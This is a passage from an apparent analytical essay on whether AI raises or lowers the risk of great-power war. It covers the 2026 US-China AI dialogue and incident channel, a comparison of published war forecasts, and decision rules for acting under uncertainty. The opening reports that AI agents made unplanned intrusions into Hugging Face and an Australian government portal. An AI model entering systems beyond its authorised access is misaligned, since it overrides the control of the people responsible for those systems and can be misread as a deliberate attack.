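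The public response in the United States has been aimed at OpenAI. Axios reported in September 2026 that a senator had opened an inquiry into the company over its agents' earlier intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. There is no sign that Australia took the intrusion into its portal for an American attack, as expected given that the two countries are close allies and OpenAI admitted what had happened.

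Neither condition would necessarily hold between the United States and China. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, wrote that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A Chinese expert at Tsinghua University also warned, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A text from the university's security centre, Tsinghua CISS, makes the same point about AI-enabled cyber incidents in general.

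Rivals have tolerated a great many deliberate cyber intrusions without resorting to force, and an accidental one ought to be easier to forgive. The exception would be an AI agent entering something like a missile-warning network during a crisis, when the victim might have little time to work out where it came from. The incidents of 2026 show that unplanned intrusions across borders can happen. How often a rival would misread one is unknown, because no publicly known incident has tested this.

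The possibility of accidents also gives governments a new excuse. A state that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway agent, so its rival might not believe a true explanation. Suppose Beijing thinks that only 10% of such intrusions from the United States are accidental, and that Washington would call every one of them an accident. A call from Washington would then leave Beijing's estimate at 10%. If Washington also handed over convincing logs of the agent's activity, and such logs were nine times as likely after a real accident as after a deliberate attack, the estimate would rise to 50%. A telephone line is therefore much more useful if the two sides have agreed beforehand on what evidence to exchange.

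### A channel and a dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the military uses of AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China treated the dialogue partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had earlier talks on climate, while the Americans saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

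Asia Society reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI while incidents involving advanced systems were becoming more common.

Trump and Xi agreed to start again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York, and within a week both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The evidence for these agreements is firmer than for the later commitment on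 military operations, which only one side has described.

The announcements left out most of the details the channel would need to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. A Chinese commentary, 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, similarly said that the two sides still had to define what counts as a major risk, decide which events to report and how quickly, and settle what would happen if one of them failed to report.

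The United States and China had promised another exchange by November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A Taiwanese newspaper article, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, then gave 27 November as the confirmed date for the next round. There is no public confirmation that the officials met that day or settled how the channel would work.

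The armed forces have separate contacts. US and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, relaying a report from the South China Morning Post. The Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements.

China has cut off military communication with the United States during the kind of crisis in which it would have been most useful. Beijing suspended its hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards. If Beijing also sees the AI channel as part of the wider relationship, it may suspend that too when relations deteriorate. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026)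 argues for building a habit of talking before a crisis. Such a habit might help officials keep using the channel during one, though the Taiwan case shows that political leaders can overrule them.

The channel's existence is evidence that both governments take accidents seriously. Its effect on the risk of war is unknown, because no public record so far shows either side using it in an emergency. Even if a call succeeded, nobody would know whether the two sides would have fought without it.

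### Tension and calm with other causes

AI advanced quickly in 2026, and relations between Washington and Beijing became friendlier. Trump and Xi had met three times by late November and expected to meet again in December. After the Shenzhen meeting, they and Putin held the first summit of the three countries' leaders and issued a joint declaration on peace. Someone who looked only at these facts might conclude that AI improves relations between great powers.

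Better relations between the United States and China can't simply be attributed to AI, because so much else was going on. American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% in 2025 before the two countries agreed on a truce, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). The truce was due to run out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so both leaders had commercial reasons to get along. They also talked about farm exports, Iran and oil shipments. It would be just as hard to attribute worse relations to AI. China's ambassador in Seoul complained in November that American plans for the alliance with South Korea seemed to be aimed at China, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026). AI might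 affect how a crisis over Korea or Taiwan unfolded, but it wouldn't have created the dispute.

The wars that provide most of the evidence are also poor substitutes for a war between great powers. American forces in Iraq and Syria, and Israeli forces in Gaza, faced opponents that couldn't destroy their cities or disable their satellites, so they could survive mistakes that might be disastrous against an equal. But commanders may also have checked their software less carefully because the risk to their own country was low. It isn't obvious whether evidence from these wars would lead us to overestimate or underestimate the danger of using AI against an equal.

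### Records that would help

Liao told VOA that there are still no concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war, and that people should develop them before "paying a terrible price". Governments could make this much easier by publishing two kinds of record.

Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, has proposed mandatory reporting of AI incidents, modelled on civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish-language article *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Aviation authorities collect reports of minor failures as well as crashes, and can compare them with the number of flights. AI reports would need a similar denominator, such as the number of agents in use, because ten unplanned intrusions in a year would be a much higher rate among a thousand agents than among a billion. The reports should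 also include how the victim first interpreted the intrusion and how long it took to find the real cause, since the danger of war depends as much on the victim's misunderstanding as on the fault itself.

Records of decisions would be even more useful, but harder to get. For each case, researchers would want to know what the officer or adviser believed before seeing the AI's output, what the output was, what the person then recommended, and what turned out to be true. The person's initial belief is the easiest of these to lose, and without it researchers can't tell whether an adviser followed the AI or already agreed with it.

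Great-power crises are too rare to provide many such cases, but armed forces make thousands of smaller judgements every year, such as whether an unknown aircraft is hostile. They could publish error rates for these without revealing how their sensors work, or give the full records to a few researchers with security clearance. The records of a crisis would probably stay secret for decades, but officials would have to start keeping them now. An adviser's first opinion is hard to reconstruct 30 years later, and software the government has since replaced may no longer run.

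## Forecasts and expert judgement

It could take more than a century of counting wars to detect AI's effect, but a forecaster can weigh theory, history and the news and give a probability today. Most published forecasts estimate how likely a great-power war is, and few estimate how much AI changes that likelihood.

### How likely a great-power war is

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts on public questions. About 3,300 people have answered its question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, and their combined forecast was 22% in early September 2026. The forecast had been 25% three months earlier and 20% in March 2023. To count, a war must kill more than 10 million people and involve countries with over 30% of the world's economic output or over half its population.

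80,000 Hours puts the chance of any great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable. The researcher who made this estimate had earlier put the chance of a major war by 2100 at 45%, by taking the historical rate of about two such wars a century and lowering it to allow for the possibility that war has become rarer. If the risk is the same every year, that implies about a 19% chance by 2050, though 80,000 Hours gives 22%. The one-in-three estimate is higher partly because it includes smaller wars.

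80,000 Hours' one-in-three chance of a great-power war is hard to reconcile with Metaculus' 22% chance of one that kills more than 10 million people. If both were right, about two in three great-power wars would be that deadly, yet 80,000 Hours expects the next one to cause fewer than a million casualties. Metaculus users must think either that such a war is more likely than 80,000 Hours does, or that it would be much deadlier.

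Definitions can determine whether a great-power war has already happened. In *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users about war between any two of the ten countries with the largest military budgets. The question closed with the answer 21 April 2024. The United States, China and Russia did not go to war with each other that month. Presumably Russia's invasion of Ukraine now counted because wartime spending had put Ukraine in the top ten. A later question defines great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Its median answer is April 2045, but only 19 people had responded.

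For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. The median expert gave a 5% chance that fighting between the United States and Russia would kill more than 500 people in a single calendar year before 2030. Metaculus users gave a 10% chance on a question with a much longer period, *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021).

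These forecasts are easier to compare as yearly rates, here calculated as if the risk were constant.

| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Any great-power war | 2050 | 33% | 1.5% |
| Metaculus | World war with over 10 million deaths | 2050 | 22% | 1.1% |
| Stevens (Metaculus users) | US–Russia war | 2050 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | US–China fighting, over 500 deaths in a year | 2030 | 10% | 1.9% |
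| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | 2030 | 6% | 1.1% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | US–Russia fighting, over 500 deaths in a year | 2030 | 5% | 0.9% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | 2030 | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The experts' rates for the two pairs add up to nearly 3% a year, above the historical 2% for all great powers together. The superforecasters' rates add up to about 1.4%. The 500-death threshold is low, though, and would include a clash that both governments quickly stopped.

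Individual forecasters disagree far more than these medians suggest. Williams and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median was 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Superforecasters had also given lower probabilities of nuclear catastrophe than experts in an earlier tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 forecasters.

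Even forecasters with excellent records can disagree widely about nuclear war. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an extreme case. In March 2022, eight such forecasters estimated a person's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. People find it difficult to tell very small probabilities apart, so this gap exaggerates how much forecasters would disagree about the chance of a war over several decades.

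All these forecasts are for the real world, which includes AI. A person who says 22% may think the chance of war would be lower with less AI, say 15%, or higher, say 30%. So even a perfectly accurate forecast would not answer Garfinkel's question.

### What forecasters have said about AI

Forecasts of AI's effect are much scarcer, and the closest ones cover only part of it. The Metaculus page on a third world war lists "AGI/ASI coming soon" among the factors that make one more likely. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The page doesn't give the size of the increase or indicate whether it accounts for ways AI could make war less likely.

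Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* asks how likely the world is to reach 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. In October 2024 the combined answer from 89 forecasters was 5%. Any estimate of AI's effect on war based on this answer depends heavily on a number that the forecasters weren't asked for.

Suppose the chance of avoiding a major conflict is 78%, in line with the other Metaculus question. If the chance of no AGI by 2050 is 10%, then 50% of futures without AGI include a major conflict, compared with 19% of futures with it, so AGI looks strongly stabilising. But if the chance of no AGI is 6%, a major conflict occurs in 17% of futures without AGI and 22% of futures with it, so AGI looks destabilising. Nobody can forecast AI accurately enough to choose between 6% and 10%.

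Williams and colleagues came closer to asking about AI's effect. They asked experts and superforecasters about an agreement under which the five permanent members of the Security Council would jointly assess the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems and suspend the uses they judged high-risk. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. No one in either group thought it would raise the risk.

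If the experts' whole 20% came from removing high-risk AI, leaving that AI in place would make the risk 25% higher than it would otherwise be. This is evidence that specialists consider some AI in nuclear command dangerous. But the agreement is designed to remove the most dangerous uses and keep the rest, such as software that reliably catches false alarms. It also wouldn't affect intelligence analysis, economic growth or conventional weapons, so readers can't infer the panel's view of AI's net effect from these answers.

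Deterrence theorists worry that better tracking could make missile submarines significantly less reliable for retaliation. Williams and colleagues also asked the panel how their forecasts of nuclear catastrophe would change if experts agreed in 2030 that this had happened to American, Russian or Chinese submarines. The median participant would not have changed their forecast, and those who would have changed theirs disagreed about whether the risk would rise or fall. Perhaps many participants assumed that a country's other nuclear forces would still deter an attack.

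Another group of forecasters mentioned ways technology could reduce risk. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked a team of Metaculus' most accurate forecasters how likely a deadly air or naval incident between American and Chinese forces was before 2028. They put the chance at 19%. Some pointed out that shooting down a drone kills nobody, and that better long-distance tracking could let the two forces stay further apart. They didn't estimate how much drones or better tracking would lower the risk.

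### What a forecast of the effect would need

A question about AI's effect on the risk of war has to specify which war, which period and what "less AI" means. Forecasters could, for example, compare the future they expect with one in which, until 2040, nobody trains a system using more computing power than the largest system of 2026. They would also have to imagine why progress had stopped, because the reason could itself affect the risk of war. A treaty between the United States and China would probably improve relations, whereas a war over Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories would not.

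Forecasts of war also depend on how fast AI advances, and experts' estimates of when it will be able to do most human work differ by decades. Suppose two people agree that the chance of war before 2050 is 30% if such AI arrives by 2035 and 20% if it doesn't. If one thinks there is an 80% chance that it will arrive by then and the other thinks 20%, their forecasts of war are 28% and 22%. Asking them separately about AI progress and about war in each case would show that they disagree only about when such AI will arrive.

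Asking about each case separately creates a new problem, because faster AI progress may not account for all of the difference in the risk of war between them. International tension may drive both AI progress and war, since frightened governments spend more on AI and are also more likely to fight.

Suppose tension is equally likely to be high or low over the next 20 years. If it is high, there is an 80% chance of a surge in AI spending and a 30% chance of war. If it is low, the figures are 20% and 10%. Let AI have no effect on war whatever. The chance of war given a surge is then

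0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%,

and without a surge it is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%.

A forecaster who gives these numbers is perfectly accurate, but anyone who takes them to show cause and effect will conclude that AI nearly doubles the risk of war.

The error can even make AI look destabilising when it is preventing wars. If a surge cuts the chance of war by a fifth at either level of tension, the chance of war given a surge falls from 26% to about 21%. That is still about one and a half times the 14% chance without a surge.

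A real forecast about New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has the same problem. It appears beside Metaculus' *If there's a US-Russia war by 2050, when will it start?* (2021). In August 2025 forecasters gave a 4.8% chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2035 if they neither renewed nor replaced the treaty after February 2026. The forecast doesn't separate the risk that would come from the missing limits from the risk that would come from relations bad enough to let the treaty lapse. Estimating the effect of losing the treaty would also require a matching forecast for the case in which it survives.

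Williams and colleagues handled this well in their questions about policies. They told participants to count only the effects of a policy and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world. Their questions about events, including the one on submarines, had no such instruction.

Another remedy is to ask forecasters to compare fast and slow AI progress at the same level of tension. In the example where AI has no effect, they would give 30% in both cases at high tension and 10% in both at low tension. The question should hold constant only the tension that exists before AI spending rises, because competition over AI may itself create tension. Holding later tension constant too would leave out one of the main ways AI could lead to war.

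People also make simple errors with conditional forecasts. If a war has a 20% chance overall, it can't have a 25% chance both with and without some event. Williams and colleagues had to discard fewer than 5% of the forecasts they analysed for contradictions of this kind, but a third of the participants had given at least one such forecast.

### Indicators that come in time

Nobody will be able to check directly a forecast of how AI changes the risk of war, because that would mean comparing a world with AI to one without it, and only one of them will exist. It might be possible to check the part about the real world in 2050, but that is too late to help anyone decide whose judgement to trust. Forecasters therefore need questions that resolve within a few years and bear on AI's effect.

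Wehsener and colleagues asked forecasters, among other things, whether the United States or China would make a neural network (the kind of program behind most modern AI) an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028. The median forecasts were 20% for the United States and 15% for China. The questions required credible public evidence by 2038, so the higher figure for the United States partly reflects American openness. One forecaster thought the step more likely in China (70%) than in the United States (60%), but gave the public only a 15% chance of learning of it if it happened in China, against 35% in the United States. Multiplying these gives 21% for the United States and about 10% for China.

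An indicator must also distinguish between rival views. If people who think AI is destabilising and people who think it is stabilising both expect neural networks in nuclear command, finding them there won't show who is right. The two groups would probably disagree about whether false alarms become rarer after a country installs AI, and about whether leaders delegate more launch authority once a rival's tracking improves, so these would be more useful indicators. But governments tend to keep information about false alarms and launch authority secret.

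Williams and colleagues tried another way to judge forecasters early, asking them to predict the median expert's answers. Some earlier research suggests that people who are good at this also forecast real events well. The experts who were worst at predicting the median for nuclear catastrophe gave a median probability of 25% themselves, compared with 2% for the best third. That is a reason to give less weight to the highest estimates, but it doesn't help much with AI's effect on war, because experts could all share the same mistake and still predict one another's answers very well.

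### Forecasting decades ahead

Most of the evidence that some people forecast world politics well comes from questions that resolve within one to six months, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The accuracy of older surveys of nuclear risk is hard to judge. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. There was no attack, but if the 20% estimate was right, there was an 80% chance of that outcome.

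Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, checked a rare set of long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and educated generalists had estimated the chance that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 the researchers could score even the 25-year forecasts from 1997.

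Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. Forecasts over longer periods were less accurate, and accuracy fell faster on the topics where specialists had no advantage in the short run. Specialist knowledge can therefore sometimes improve political forecasts over decades, but it is hard to know in advance on which subjects it will help.

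The researchers chose favourable subjects, which change slowly and have fairly well-understood causes. Even so, their samples were small, their probability scale was flawed and the forecasters worked in a hurry. The results also depend on how history happened to turn out. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had happened before 2022, the specialists' advantage disappeared. If the world avoided such a war partly by luck, that luck may account for some of the specialists' good scores.

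These results give little reason to trust long-range forecasts of AI's effect on war. A forecaster who predicts whether each of 30 countries will build a nuclear bomb has 30 outcomes to learn from, but there are at most a few great-power wars in 25 years. The causes are also less familiar. Specialists in 1997 had seen several countries build nuclear weapons, but nobody has seen great powers acquire AI that can replace most human workers.

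Tetlock and colleagues also discuss how people combine risks over time. If the risk of war is 1% a year, some people add the yearly risks and put the risk over a century at 100%, while others average them and put it at 1%. The right answer is 63%. Doubling the yearly risk would raise the risk over a century only to 87%, but would raise the risk over 25 years from 22% to 40%. Someone who says that AI doubles the risk therefore needs to say whether they mean the yearly risk.

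### Direction and expected risk

A forecaster who isn't sure of AI's effect can still describe that uncertainty precisely. Let *R* be the probability of a great-power war before 2050 with AI, divided by the probability with less AI. An *R* of 2 means AI doubles the risk, and an *R* of 0.5 means AI halves it. The natural logarithm of *R* is convenient because doubling and halving the risk shift it by equal amounts in opposite directions, and zero means no effect.

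Suppose a person's beliefs about the logarithm of *R* follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from any survey or study. They represent someone who leans towards thinking AI is destabilising but could easily be wrong. The median of *R* is e^0.2, or 1.22, and there is an 80% chance that *R* lies between 0.64 and 2.3.

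Zero is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance that AI raises the risk is 66%. That is well short of high confidence. Yet the expected value of *R* is

e^(0.2 + 0.5²/2) = 1.38,

so expected risk is 38% higher with AI. If the chance of war with less AI were 20%, it would be about 28% with AI, averaged over this person's uncertainty. The average is higher than the median because large increases count for more than equally likely decreases. Doubling a 20% risk adds 20 percentage points, while halving it removes only 10.

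To be 90% confident that AI raises the risk, the person would need a mean 1.28 standard deviations above zero. If the mean stayed the same, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.16. The table compares this with two other sets of beliefs.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that AI raises the risk | Median change in risk | Expected change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 66% | +22% | +38% |
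| 0.2 | 0.156 | 90% | +22% | +24% |
| 0.64 | 0.5 | 90% | +90% | +115% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 42% | −10% | +3% |

In the second row, the person is much more confident that AI is destabilising, but the expected increase in risk falls from 38% to 24% because the worst outcomes now look less likely. In the third row, the person knows no more about the size of the effect than at the start, and is confident that AI is destabilising only because it would probably nearly double the risk. In the last row, AI probably makes war less likely, but expected risk is slightly higher.

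The expected figures are more sensitive to assumptions than the chance that AI raises the risk. They depend on the shape of the distribution, especially on how likely very large increases are. They also assume that the person knows the risk with less AI and is unsure about the risk with it, whereas real forecasts such as Metaculus' 22% already account for AI. If 22% is right, the same beliefs about *R* imply an average risk of about 20% with less AI, so AI adds only about 2 percentage points. The chance that AI raises the risk is 66% either way.

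A standard deviation of 0.16 would require much more precise knowledge than anyone seems to have. The person would have to be 80% sure that AI's effect lay between no change and a 50% increase. By comparison, the middle half of the experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought the agreement on AI in nuclear command would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4% to 40%. A bell curve with a middle half that wide, on the same logarithmic scale, has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Disagreement within a group is only a rough guide to how unsure each member should be, but the experts were judging one narrow policy, and AI's net effect includes many others.

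A person who starts at 66% could also reach 90% through new evidence, but that evidence would have to be nearly five times as likely to appear if AI raises the risk of war as if AI lowers it. Eighty years without a great-power war would be about equally strong evidence that the historical rate had not doubled.

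## Deciding what to do without knowing the direction

Someone who thinks there is a 65% chance that AI is destabilising doesn't have high confidence, but may still have to decide what to do. Waiting to be 90% sure is also a decision, because governments will keep buying military AI in the meantime. How sure someone needs to be depends on how much each option would gain if they are right and lose if they are wrong.

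Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two projects. The first is a campaign to persuade the great powers to use less AI in their armed forces. It does 10 units of good if AI makes war more likely, but 8 units of harm if AI makes war less likely, because the armed forces give up systems that would have prevented wars. The second is a crisis hotline between rival governments, which does 2 units of good in either case. These numbers are invented for illustration.

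If *p* is the probability that AI is destabilising, restraint is worth on average

10*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 18*p* − 8.

The expected value of restraint exceeds the hotline's 2 once *p*, the probability that restraint helps, passes 56%. At 65% it is 3.7, so the foundation should choose restraint despite a 35% chance of doing harm. Requiring a probability of 90% would make sense only if mistaken restraint lost 70 instead of 8.

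Learning the answer first would be better still. The foundation would then have a 65% chance of choosing restraint and gaining 10, and a 35% chance of choosing the hotline and gaining 2, for an average of 7.2. That is 3.5 more than the 3.7 it would average by choosing restraint without knowing the answer. Doubt about the direction therefore nearly halves the expected gain, but choosing restraint is still better than doing nothing.

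### Expected value

The foundation has so far followed the standard rule for decisions under uncertainty: weight each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. The rule helps people see where they disagree. Someone who puts the probability at 50% values restraint at 1 and should fund the hotline, while someone who puts it at 70% values restraint at 4.6. The stakes matter as much as the probability. If mistaken restraint lost 14 instead of 8, the hotline would be the better choice even at 65%.

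The 10 and the 8 are averages over effects of very different sizes. As the earlier risk-ratio example showed, AI can be more likely to lower the risk of war than to raise it and still raise the expected risk. Two people who both say 65% may therefore disagree about restraint, because one thinks that if AI is destabilising, the effect could be disastrous.

Nobody has good grounds for saying 65% instead of 50%, but the recommendation changes between the two. Several other approaches are meant to avoid relying on a single number.

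### Policies that do well enough in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making for cases of deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes the procedure using flood defences:

1. Analysts describe many plausible futures and work out how each policy would perform in each of them.
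2. They compare the policies by some criterion, such as the chance of flooding or the regret a policy could cause.
3. They use the results to invent better policies, such as a new arrangement of walls, and to add futures in which the choice of policy makes a difference.
4. They repeat this until they understand the trade-offs.

Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved in the same future. If AI is stabilising, a foundation that chose restraint loses 8 when it could have gained 2, a regret of 10. If AI is destabilising, a foundation that chose the hotline gains 2 when it could have gained 10, a regret of 8. A foundation that wants to minimise its largest possible regret should therefore choose the hotline, even though restraint has the higher expected value at a 65% probability that AI is destabilising.

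A better policy may remove the conflict. Suppose the foundation could campaign for restraint that lapses after a few years unless governments renew it. If this gains 8 when AI is destabilising and loses only 3 when it is stabilising, its largest regret is 5, and its expected value is 4.15 at a 65% chance that AI is destabilising. It beats both original projects on both criteria. These figures are convenient, and a real expiry date might not limit the losses so well. But negotiators can usually change the terms of a proposal as well as accept or reject it.

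In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose a related method called robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. If a gain of 1 is good enough, the hotline succeeds whether AI is stabilising or destabilising, but restraint succeeds only if AI is destabilising. If the gain must be at least 5, the hotline never succeeds. Decision-makers have to set the standard themselves, and the standard they set can determine which option they choose.

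Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss the objection that robust satisficing may be plausible only because people are quietly relying on the probabilities they claimed not to have. Suppose analysts write down 100 futures and AI is destabilising in 80 of them. Restraint then does well in those 80, but this is a reason to choose it only if the futures are about equally likely. The analysts may have written 80 dangerous futures because most of the literature is about dangers.

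The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for a good-enough outcome when they could count robustness as one merit among others and look for the best option. Mogensen and Thorstad look for a justification in decision theory and the theory of voting. For AI and war, the procedure seems more useful than the rule, because people who follow it have to search for policies that would succeed whether AI makes war more or less likely.

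### Precaution

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AI and war, this principle would mean that governments shouldn't wait for high confidence before acting. But they couldn't use it to choose a measure, because forgoing an AI system could also cause serious damage if that system would have recognised a false alarm.

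A stricter form of precaution is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but the choice then depends on which effects the foundation counts. If it counts only the effects of its own project, it should prefer the hotline, which gains at least 2, to restraint, which could lose 8.

Now suppose the foundation counts the state of the whole world. Without either project, AI does harm worth 30 if it is destabilising and none if it is stabilising. The worst case is then −28 with the hotline and −20 with restraint, so restraint is better. Two cautious donors would therefore choose differently if one was afraid of causing a war and the other was afraid of the worst war.

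The strict form also ignores probability. Counted by the state of the world, restraint would remain the right choice even if AI were 99% likely to be stabilising and restraint would therefore lose 7.8 on average, which few people would accept.

Precaution is more convincing as a reason to prefer measures that governments can undo, such as pausing a military programme, because they can't reverse a nuclear war. The argument is weaker when a country pauses alone, because it may never catch up with a rival that kept going.

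### Cluelessness

All these approaches assume that the foundation knows what its projects would achieve in each case. *Cluelessness*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, considers the more radical doubt that most consequences of any action are unforeseeable. Helping an old lady across the road, for example, delays other people by a few seconds. This changes which children some of those people conceive, and everything those children go on to do.

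Greaves doesn't think such cases should worry anyone. Helping the old lady might lead to an additional dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her might too, through an equally plausible chain of events. The two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, leaving only the foreseeable effects.

The uncertain effects of different options don't cancel out when people have specific reasons for expecting each option to turn out better, the reasons are of different kinds, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this does good and that it does harm. She also mentions a government's decision about whether to go to war.

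Restraint on military AI could also either lower or raise the risk of war. It may keep submarines hidden, but it may also leave early-warning systems prone to false alarms. These arguments involve different mechanisms, so we can't assume that they cancel out. Both are inconclusive, but that doesn't mean the probability must be 50%.

One way to represent this state of mind is with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the evidence allows anything from 45% to 75%. Restraint is then worth between 0.1 and 5.5, and the hotline is worth 2 throughout. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

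- Liberal. An option is permissible unless some other option is better at every probability in the range. The foundation may choose either project.
- Restrictive. An option is permissible only if no other option is better at any probability in the range. The foundation may choose neither.
- Supervaluational. If an option is best at some probabilities and not at others, it is indeterminate whether choosing it is permissible. That is the position of both projects.

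Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising account of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. But in the foundation's case, all three rules forbid doing nothing, because the hotline is better than doing nothing at every probability in the range. People who are deeply unsure whether AI makes war more or less likely can still be wrong to do nothing, if they have at least one option like the hotline.

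Someone thoroughly clueless about the effects of our actions would doubt that any project is certain to do more good than harm. A hotline, for instance, might make two governments comfortable enough to continue an arms race that a bad scare would have ended. If arguments like this are strong enough, the doubt is justified.

Greaves herself raises a sceptical reply, that a rational person settles on some probability and acts on it, so these cases are not special. She also points out that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage to decide. She leaves open how deep the problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues instead that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

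*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and basing the decision on the rest. In one version, a person looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries they aren't clueless about and does what is best for them. The main objection is that bracketing can produce circular rankings, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Someone with such preferences might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option they started with and less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of their theory to sequences of choices avoids this problem.

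They think that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. It wouldn't restore the case for restraint on military AI, because the effect of restraint on people alive today is also in doubt. It might lead a donor to leave the subject and buy mosquito nets instead. The dispute continues. In August 2026 a competition on the Effective Altruism Forum for critiques of cluelessness drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*), and the judges chose not to award the prize of up to $50,000 reserved for an outstanding entry.

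Greaves's comparison with everyday decisions seems the most useful reply for governments, because they must decide whether to buy an early-warning system even if they consider themselves clueless. Donors have more freedom, since they can give to causes where the arguments are less evenly matched.

### Which proposals depend on the direction

Real proposals differ in how much they depend on AI's net effect. In the earlier invented case, the chance of war started at 20%, better tracking of submarines added 3 percentage points, and better intelligence subtracted 4, leaving 19%. Hiding the submarines cancelled the first effect and lowered the chance to 16%, but halving the use of AI would halve both effects and raise the chance to 19.5%.

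If tracking adds 6 points instead of 3, AI is destabilising and the chance of war is 22%. Hiding the submarines still lowers it to 16%, and halving the use of AI now helps too, lowering it to 21%. Policies that remove one particular danger tend to be worth having in both cases, while those that change how much AI there is, or who has it, can help in one case and do harm in the other.

| Proposal | If AI is destabilising | If AI is stabilising | What else matters |
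|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Helps | Helps | How much each side gives away |
| Human control of nuclear use | Helps | Helps | Whether the human has time to think |
| Testing | Helps | Helps | Whether users then trust the system too much |
| Agreement on autonomous incidents | Helps | Helps | Whether rivals believe each other |
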